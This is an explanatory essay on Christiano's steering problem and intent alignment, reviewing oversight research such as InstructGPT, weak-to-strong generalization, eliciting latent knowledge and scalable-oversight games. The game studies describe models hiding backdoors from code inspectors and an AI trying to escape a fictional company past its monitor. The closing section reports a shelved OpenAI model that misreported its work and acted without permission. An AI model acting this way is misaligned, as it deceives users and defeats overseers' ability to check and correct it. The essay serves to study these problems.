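Christiano outlines a form of bootstrapping for the missing part. The expert trains a weak agent by demonstrating good behaviour, giving feedback or letting it infer the expert's goals. The two then work together to find better decisions. Imitation is less of a problem here than in the car example, because the first agent is supposed to be weaker than its teacher.

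Christiano listed several unsolved problems. Engineers would need learning methods that are robust and can manage with few rewards. The expert and the agent, working together with extra time, would also have to outperform the agent alone while remaining aligned. Even if these problems were solved, he expected anything beyond model-free learning to require more work.

### Trying to help

The slides use the word "aligned" without defining it. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano later called this intent alignment, as he explained to AXRP in 2021. Here H is the person being helped, whereas in the steering problem H was the helper.

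Suppose H wants fruit. A believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned because it is trying to do what H wants, even though it is wrong about what that is. A should also judge whether to ask first, considering how much the choice matters to H and how annoying the question would be, and it may get that wrong too.

Christiano allows an aligned AI to make serious mistakes. It may fail to foresee a harmful side effect, or not realize that its operator would object to it. It may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. More knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. For very weak machines, the word "aligned" may mean nothing, since a program that cannot recognize its operator can hardly be trying to help.

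The steering problem makes no such division between motive and ability. A helper who books the conference hall for the wrong week is less useful than Hugh, even if it means well. A machine that was never aligned could match Hugh in every project people gave it while waiting for a chance to take over, and it might pass the 2014 test until then. Intent alignment therefore deals directly with the unwanted goals that Christiano had earlier set aside.

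Christiano had faulted the steering problem for being imprecise, but he called his new definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what it means for a machine to try to do something, and engineers cannot simply assume that a machine wants whatever they trained it to achieve. He thought the phrase "what H wants" was an even bigger problem. He hoped a more exact concept lay behind the definition, but thought researchers might have to make significant progress before they could tell.

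Some readers doubted that the division was in the right place. One asked about a machine that uses inverse reinforcement learning and infers a completely wrong goal. The definition gives no way to tell whether such a machine is trying to help but mistaken about what its user wants, or is just pursuing something else. Another reader worried that a well-meaning AI could corrupt people's values, for example through irresistible but invalid arguments like those Soares had described. Under the new definition this would be a failure of competence, and the reader feared that researchers would consider it less urgent. Christiano did regard many of the problems he had excluded as much less urgent, and expected them to need quite different techniques.

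Christiano had followed Bostrom in speaking of a "control problem", and had used "alignment" for building machines that share human values. He switched to "alignment" because some people were concerned about the word "control". He also saw a small difference in meaning, since locking a hostile AI in a secure computer would control it, while alignment means avoiding the hostility altogether.

A machine that tries to help but achieves very little is still aligned, so Christiano had to make performance a separate requirement. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, he looked for algorithms that are "secure, competitive, and scalable", and thought most research programs were very unlikely to produce them. The table compares the four formulations.

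| Formulation | What is given | What is sought | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering problem, 2014 | Black boxes with Hugh's abilities | A program | It can replace a well-motivated Hugh at little extra cost |
| Minimal gap | Existing AI techniques and their foreseeable improvements | A scalable control technique | AI serves our values nearly as well as it can serve others |
| Aligned analog, 2017 | The ingredients of a benchmark AI | Another AI with the same ingredients | It is aligned and nearly as efficient, even as the ingredients improve |
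| Intent alignment, 2018 | No particular ability or technique | A powerful AI | It is trying to do what its operator wants |

### Was it the founding question?

The steering problem could be called the founding question of Christiano's research program. The best evidence is in his 2014 text, *The steering problem*, where he wrote that the question had explicitly motivated three pieces of his own work: a formal definition of judgment after reflection, an alternative to goal-directed behaviour, and simple protocols for delegating to untrusted agents. Versions of all three appear in his later designs.

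Christiano had already formalized idealized deliberation in 2012, so the question may have given that idea a new use. His 2015 grant proposal was about human oversight.

The abridged version of *The steering problem* that Christiano posted in 2018 is harder to interpret. He placed it near the start of a series on iterated amplification, his plan for training increasingly capable agents with help from earlier ones, but noted that later posts in the series had superseded most of the original document. He still kept the question, the definitions and the reasons for working on it.

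Rafael Harth, who had read much of the series twice, commented that he could not see why it included the steering problem. He wrote that the problem resembled intent alignment but required stronger assumptions about the AI, and that the rest of the series seemed to be about intent alignment. As he understood it, the steering problem is how to use a trained system that performs at human level for good. Iterated amplification, by contrast, is a way to train a system from the beginning.

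Ben Pace replied that the post had helped him understand why the details in the other posts mattered. It explained that people would be able to build AI for well-defined tasks without knowing how to define "useful", and turned this into a clear open problem. Harth found that motivation trivial, because most training procedures obviously reward the wrong thing. Pace pointed out that the concept Harth was relying on, "outer alignment", had no name or write-up when Christiano posted the series. Pace agreed that the question assumes human-level performance and that much of iterated amplification does not.

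Harth was right that the later designs do not need the question, but he overstated the contrast. Two of the four boxes in the 2014 document are learners, which a programmer can train from the first example onwards. The reinforcement learner that Christiano imports in his slides is the same kind of box, though it is not guaranteed to match a human. Pace's defence is mainly about how people came to understand the research, and a post can be an excellent introduction to research that does not depend on it.

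The standard that the question set can fairly be called "founding". From 2014 onwards, Christiano wanted machines that serve people and give up very little performance. He kept that requirement when he replaced Hugh with a benchmark AI, and again when he asked for competitive algorithms. The word is too strong for his methods, because his interest in deliberation is older than the question, and readers can follow or criticize iterated amplification without imagining a Hugh-level box.

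The question became somewhat more relevant again once engineers had a powerful predictor. *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* advertised jobs on Christiano's team at OpenAI, which was working on the company's language model GPT-3. He thought it would be much better to offer customers a model trying to help them than one trying to predict the next word of internet text. GPT-3 had no contract, but his team did not have to treat it as a black box, because OpenAI could train it further.

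## The question put to trained language models

A pretrained language model is the closest thing engineers have built to one of Christiano's boxes. They feed a neural network an enormous amount of text and adjust it until it predicts each next word well. People can define this task exactly, as Christiano required of his boxes. The network gives every possible next word a probability, and its score improves as it gives more probability to the word that actually comes next. The score does not measure whether the text the model writes is useful to the person who asked for it.

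If a conference organizer types "Which of these two speakers should open the meeting?" into such a model, it may continue with a list of more questions, because on the internet a question like this often appears in a survey or an exam paper. The model may be able to produce a sensible answer, but that is not the most likely continuation. Users learned to get good answers by typing the start of a document in which one would come next, for example three questions with well-argued replies, followed by their own question. This is a simple form of elicitation, which means getting a trained model to apply the knowledge and skill it already has to a task.

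The trick works less well when people rarely write good answers. Most web pages headed "A cure for the common cold" are quackery, so an accurate predictor will continue that heading with quackery, and a better predictor will write more convincing quackery.

A language model only partly resembles the 2014 box, because it comes with no guarantee about its answer to a particular question. Its score is an average over all kinds of text, so nobody can promise that its answers are never predictably worse than Hugh's. Its abilities are also too uneven to match those of any single Hugh.

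Engineers who own a model can also inspect and retrain its weights (the network's internal parameters), which the steering problem rules out. A customer who uses the same model over the internet can only send and receive text, and so is much closer to the position of the programmer Christiano imagined.

### A comment in October 2020

In *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, Christiano argued that GPT-3 was similar enough to a possible future general AI for his team to work on important alignment problems "without relying on conjecture or speculative analogies". A commenter, jbash, objected that he did not see how anyone could define "helping" at that stage. He could imagine paying for the best possible text predictor, but not for one that somebody had muddied with their own idea of helpfulness.

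Another reader agreed that the helpful programs of the time were irritating, and gave Microsoft's Clippy as an example. But this reader thought Christiano was attempting the hard version of the problem, defining helpfulness well enough to train a system on it, and might quite plausibly fail. The reply linked to one post by Christiano on the definition and another on the motivation. *The steering problem* lists an incoming link from a comment left under the job advertisement on 2 October 2020, so it was very probably one of these two posts.

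jbash's position deserves a better answer than Clippy. He wanted the raw ability and was willing to do the steering himself, as a programmer with a black box would. A further reply conceded that GPT-3 was the better product for anyone who really wanted to predict internet text, but pointed out that few of OpenAI's customers did. For the others, imitating a person who is trying to help was an improvement on imitating a person who is writing an article, even if nobody could define "help" precisely.

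Christiano's team spent about 60 per cent of its effort on tasks too hard for people to evaluate. It was training models to summarize more text than its human trainers had time to read, and weaker models worked on shorter passages to help oversee stronger ones. Part of another 20 per cent went on whether human overseers could use "knowledge" a model had acquired in training, which he called the biggest open problem. Yudkowsky had called the team's published results directly relevant to real alignment problems, but he thought the team was "pretty doomed". Christiano understood his objection to be that the plan had only moved the main difficulties into its vaguest part.

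### Learning what people prefer

OpenAI soon had evidence about how much of GPT-3's ability its users were missing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Long Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), which Christiano co-wrote, describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to other instructions, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

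Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. That figure fell to 71 per cent when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples, so prompting closed only part of the gap between the models.

The small model had less than a hundredth of the parameters, and almost certainly knew less and predicted internet text worse. It was more useful to the raters because its training had aimed at something closer to what they wanted. This supports the steering problem's distinction between ability and usefulness, since a real system was less useful than its abilities allowed, and a modest amount of human judgment greatly narrowed that gap.

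The study is weaker evidence about the question itself. The researchers changed the model's weights, so they did not treat the model as a black box. They also measured whether a rater liked an answer, not whether a program could replace Hugh in a project lasting weeks. A rater's preference has the same weakness as the satisfaction survey at the conference dinner, and it is a poor guide when the rater cannot tell which answer is right.

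### Amateurs in charge of a model that knows more

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted to study that harder case before it became urgent. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), she proposed working on existing models that already are, or could become, "superhuman" at a particular task. Researchers would struggle to tell whether this work had succeeded, because they cannot grade answers that are better than their own.

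Her solution, called sandwiching, is to choose a task where the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. For example, a model may know more medicine than most patients but less than most doctors. Patients try to get the best medical advice they can from the model without help from doctors, who only grade the advice afterwards. The patients are in the position everyone will be in when models know more than any expert.

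Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Their participants answered exam questions in subjects they had not studied, and questions about long passages they had no time to read properly. They could chat with a language model that was often wrong. With its help they did substantially better than they had alone, and better than the model alone, so they must have caught some of its mistakes while using what it got right.

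These participants had only a text box, which makes the experiment closer to the 2014 question than InstructGPT was. But the useful system they produced was a team that included a person. Hugh's replacement is supposed to save human labour, and this team saves little because a person has to challenge the model's answers on every exam question.

### How much of the gap closes

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the amateur. They trained it on a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The small model represents human supervisors, and the large one represents a system with more knowledge than they have. If the large model merely imitated the small one, it would make the same mistakes, but it might do better if it used the labels as a hint about what the intended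 task was.

They measured the result with a quantity called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy the large model reaches when the researchers train it on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student that learned from it 72 per cent, and the same student trained on correct labels 80 per cent. Then

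PGR = (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6.

The student has recovered 60 per cent of the ability it might have lost to its teacher's mistakes. A PGR of 0 means it does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the mistakes did no harm.

On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model four years older. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the researchers also trained it to keep its confident answers when the teacher disagreed. The basic method recovered only about 10 per cent on the task closest to usefulness, predicting which of two answers from a chat assistant a person would prefer.

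PGR resembles the gap that Christiano wanted to minimize after he moved on from the steering problem, but it is measured from the teacher's accuracy rather than from zero. If the teacher scores 78.0, the student 78.6 and the ceiling 79.0, the PGR is also 0.6, although the whole gap is only one point. PGR also doesn't show which errors remain. A bank should not be reassured that a student has recovered most of the gap if its few remaining errors are all on fraud cases.

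Burns and colleagues acknowledged a more basic difference between their experiment and the future they had in mind. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a large one to imitate, because they follow no pattern found in ordinary text. But the training data is full of human mistakes, so a model far more capable than people might predict those mistakes very well and learn to reproduce them when people supervise it.

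### The model that simulates its listener

*Eliciting latent knowledge* discusses that possibility by describing a machine that predicts what tampered cameras will show. In one example, a thief takes a diamond from a vault and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The machine predicts the camera's image correctly because it has modelled the theft, but its owners see only a diamond in the image.

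The owners can try to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads the machine's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where they know the answer themselves. Two quite different reporters would give perfect answers in all those cases:

- One translates what the machine has worked out about the diamond into plain language.
- The other works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and gives that as its answer.

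The two reporters disagree only when the picture would fool a person, and the owners have no correct labels for those cases. Adding examples that the owners can label correctly would not help, because both reporters would answer all of them correctly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to favour the first reporter, looked for a case in which each would fail, and left the problem open.

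The second reporter also exposes a weakness in the 2014 contract for question-answering, because a box that answers with whatever Hugh would believe meets the contract. That may be good enough for a machine at Hugh's level, since Hugh would have been fooled too. But if the machine knows more than Hugh, a programmer could have a box that always meets the contract and still never learn about the theft.

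This is a theoretical worst-case argument, and the three did not claim that any existing model contained such a reporter. In practice the truth might be simpler to learn than a detailed simulation of what people believe, and researchers have begun to test this in experiments.

### Labels without people

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) went further than Burns by removing the teacher. Its method, internal coherence maximization, has a pretrained model label a set of examples itself. A program searches for the labels that fit together best, given what the model has already learned.

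"Fit together" means two things. Each label should be easy for the model to predict from all the others, and the labels should not contradict one another. If D is the set of labelled examples, its score is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label given the others, I(D) is the number of contradictions, and α sets their relative weight.

One illustration has four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. The statements in each pair contradict each other, so they can't both be labeled true. That still allows the labels false, true, false, true, which express a single idea of harmlessness, and false, true, true, false, which do not. Suppose the model gives each label a probability of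 0.9 in the first set and 0.3 in the second. Then P(D) is 4 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.4 for the first and 4 × ln 0.3 ≈ −4.8 for the second, so the program selects the first, even though nobody has told it that lying is bad.

With thousands of examples, the program cannot try every combination of labels. It starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on, which helps it avoid getting stuck early. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

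Wen and colleagues tested the method on four tasks: checking solutions to school mathematics problems, telling true answers from common misconceptions, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. They included the last task to test ability, not because they wanted models to do it. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama models they fine-tuned on labels from three sources.

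| Task | Model's own labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct answers) | 75.1 |
| Misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct answers) | 81.9 |
| Helpfulness | 68.0 | 65.5 (paid annotators) | 65.2 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct answers) | 77.0 |

The researchers found these results suspiciously good, so they repeated the work using a file with the correct labels removed. One of them also replicated it independently on a different model with different code.

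On the gender task, five human annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time. Using their accuracy in place of the weak teacher's gives a PGR of (79.7 − 60) / (80.5 − 60) ≈ 0.96. The estimate of human accuracy rests on only 100 pairs of posts, but the gap between the annotators and the program is wide. The program drew out nearly all of an ability that its users lacked, without using their judgments.

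The misconceptions task is relevant to the two reporters because "what people commonly believe" is also a coherent way to label the answers, and a model trained on human text could follow it. The search mostly found the true labels instead. But somebody has already corrected these misconceptions in print, so "what a well-informed writer would say" fits the labels just as well as "what is true". The two would give different labels only on questions that no writer has answered correctly, and researchers have no answer key for those.

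### A program around a predictor

Of these experiments, this one most closely matches Christiano's question as he worded it. The search needs only the probabilities that the model gives to labels, and the rest is an ordinary program, so a programmer could run it without access to the model's internals. The fine-tuning that follows would require that access, but Wen and colleagues also tested putting the labelled examples in the model's prompt.

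The method itself produces only a classifier, so the researchers also tried using it to train an assistant. They applied a version of it to 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the resulting labels, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. They compared this assistant with one whose reward model was trained on the human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. The two did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and programming.

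However, another of Anthropic's reward models scored the two assistants, so the comparison is between scores given by a machine. The helpfulness row in the table has a related limit, because the correct answer there is the majority opinion of four people. The model can therefore beat a single annotator by agreeing with the group, and the test cannot detect advice better than the group's.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which their method had to fail. They imagined a reader who prefers poems that mention the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. The model did no better than guessing. It shouldn't be faulted for this, since a human assistant wouldn't have guessed the preference either. The failure shows that the method finds concepts that are prominent in what the model has learned, such as mathematical correctness. A particular user's purposes have to come from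 the user, and the researchers still wanted people to write the principles an assistant should follow and to check that the model was interpreting them as intended.

In one control experiment, the researchers trained models on labels that were as accurate as the model's own but had mistakes placed at random, and these models did worse than those trained on the model's own labels. The researchers suspected that the model's own labels better suit its understanding of the task. If so, the result is less reassuring than it looks, because the model's remaining mistakes also suit its understanding, and searching further for coherence will tend to preserve them.

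*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why the method works. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of everything the model does on a set of questions. The more likely a set of answers is, the fewer bits it takes to encode using the model. If the model gave each of 100 yes-or-no labels a probability of 0.9 based on the labels before it, encoding them all would take about 15 bits, compared with 100 bits if the labels were unpredictable. Searching for coherent answers therefore means searching for the answers that are simplest under the pretrained model.

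Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity alone cannot separate a person's values from their mistakes. Their result allows for a language in which the sensible explanation is short, but they gave no reason to expect one. A model trained on human writing may be such a language, because people constantly write about one another's aims and errors. The pretrained model would then be a source of the "normative assumptions" they called for, though nobody has written down or checked those assumptions. The 2026 paper describes the whole process as semi-supervised, since human-written text provided some of the supervision.

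### Odds for a chain of overseers

Christiano's answer to models too capable for their judges to evaluate was bootstrapping, in which each aligned system helps people oversee the next, more capable one. AI companies have adopted versions of it. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI aimed to build a system aligned well enough to help solve all the other alignment problems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the probability that such a chain of oversight would succeed.

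They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker model, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model has a rating for each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the ratings are G and H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard an even chance. If it is 400 points behind, it wins one game in eleven.

The researchers had language models play four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and another inspects the program. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides who has won.

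In Debate, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judges. In Backdoor Code, however, attackers gained more from general ability than inspectors did, because stronger attackers more often wrote hidden faults that worked. Their working faults were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers.

Dividing the climb in ability into smaller steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the final Houdini is 500 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game, and a point of general ability is worth a point in either role. If the Guard faces this Houdini directly, it wins 15 per cent of the time. With one model in between, each Guard is only 50 points behind its opponent and wins 43 per cent of the time, so both win about 18 per cent of the time (0.43²). With two models in between,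 each Guard is slightly ahead and wins 55 per cent of the time, but all three win only 16 per cent of the time. A chain of two steps is therefore the best option in this case, though it still fails about 82 per cent of the time.

Using the ratings from their own games and a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues found that the best chain succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. For comparison, they cited the US requirement that aircraft have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours.

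These percentages should not be read as forecasts. The measure of general ability came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer, and pretending to escape in a story is much easier than escaping. The calculation also assumes that each Guard plays a single game and that one defeat is final, whereas developers can test a model many times before they trust it, and Christiano expected later overseers to catch some earlier mistakes. However, the hidden faults were often obvious to people, and a determined opponent could do better. The study tests Christiano's proposed solution but provides little evidence about whether the steering problem can be solved. Its most useful result for that solution may be that the odds depend heavily on the game, so designers have some freedom to choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer.

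### An able model that stayed on the shelf

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* describes the model as more capable than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says OpenAI shelved it because it deceived users more than its predecessor had, at times misreporting what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe.

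Both faults make a program less useful by Christiano's definition, though OpenAI was not applying it. If a program misreports its work, somebody has to check all of it, and using the program no longer saves human labour. If it goes beyond what its users authorized, the project has side effects that it would not have had with Hugh. By the 2014 standard, a model can become better at every task in its tests and still be a worse replacement for a person.

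Caution alone would not have met that standard either. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had to find a line between a model that stays within its scope and one that gives up as soon as a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on the tendency to give up, which OpenAI calls laziness. An assistant that asks the conference committee to approve every email is safe but nearly useless, while one that signs a hotel contract without asking may be useful but unsafe.

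Steering had not improved steadily along with ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the earlier model that September, describes a test the company had built to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Weeks later, the next version was not reliable enough to release. Astra's score of zero on OpenAI's own test was poor evidence about its successor, and Christiano wanted a scalable technique to give that kind of assurance about later models.

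The case resembles the steering problem but doesn't test it. In the steering problem, engineers are given a finished ability and have to make it useful, whereas OpenAI had full access to the model's weights and had trained its ability and conduct together. Training may also have produced the bad conduct, as it has in smaller experiments.

OpenAI released a successor in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company presented GPT-6.2 Astra as its most capable model for complex professional work and said that the documents it produces follow users' directions more closely. The company had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. That precaution limits what a model can do without changing what it tries to do, so it is AI control in today's sense rather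 than Christiano's. The delay of less than two months suggests that OpenAI could bear the commercial cost of waiting. But customers received a different model, and the ability in GPT-6.1 Astra never became a product.
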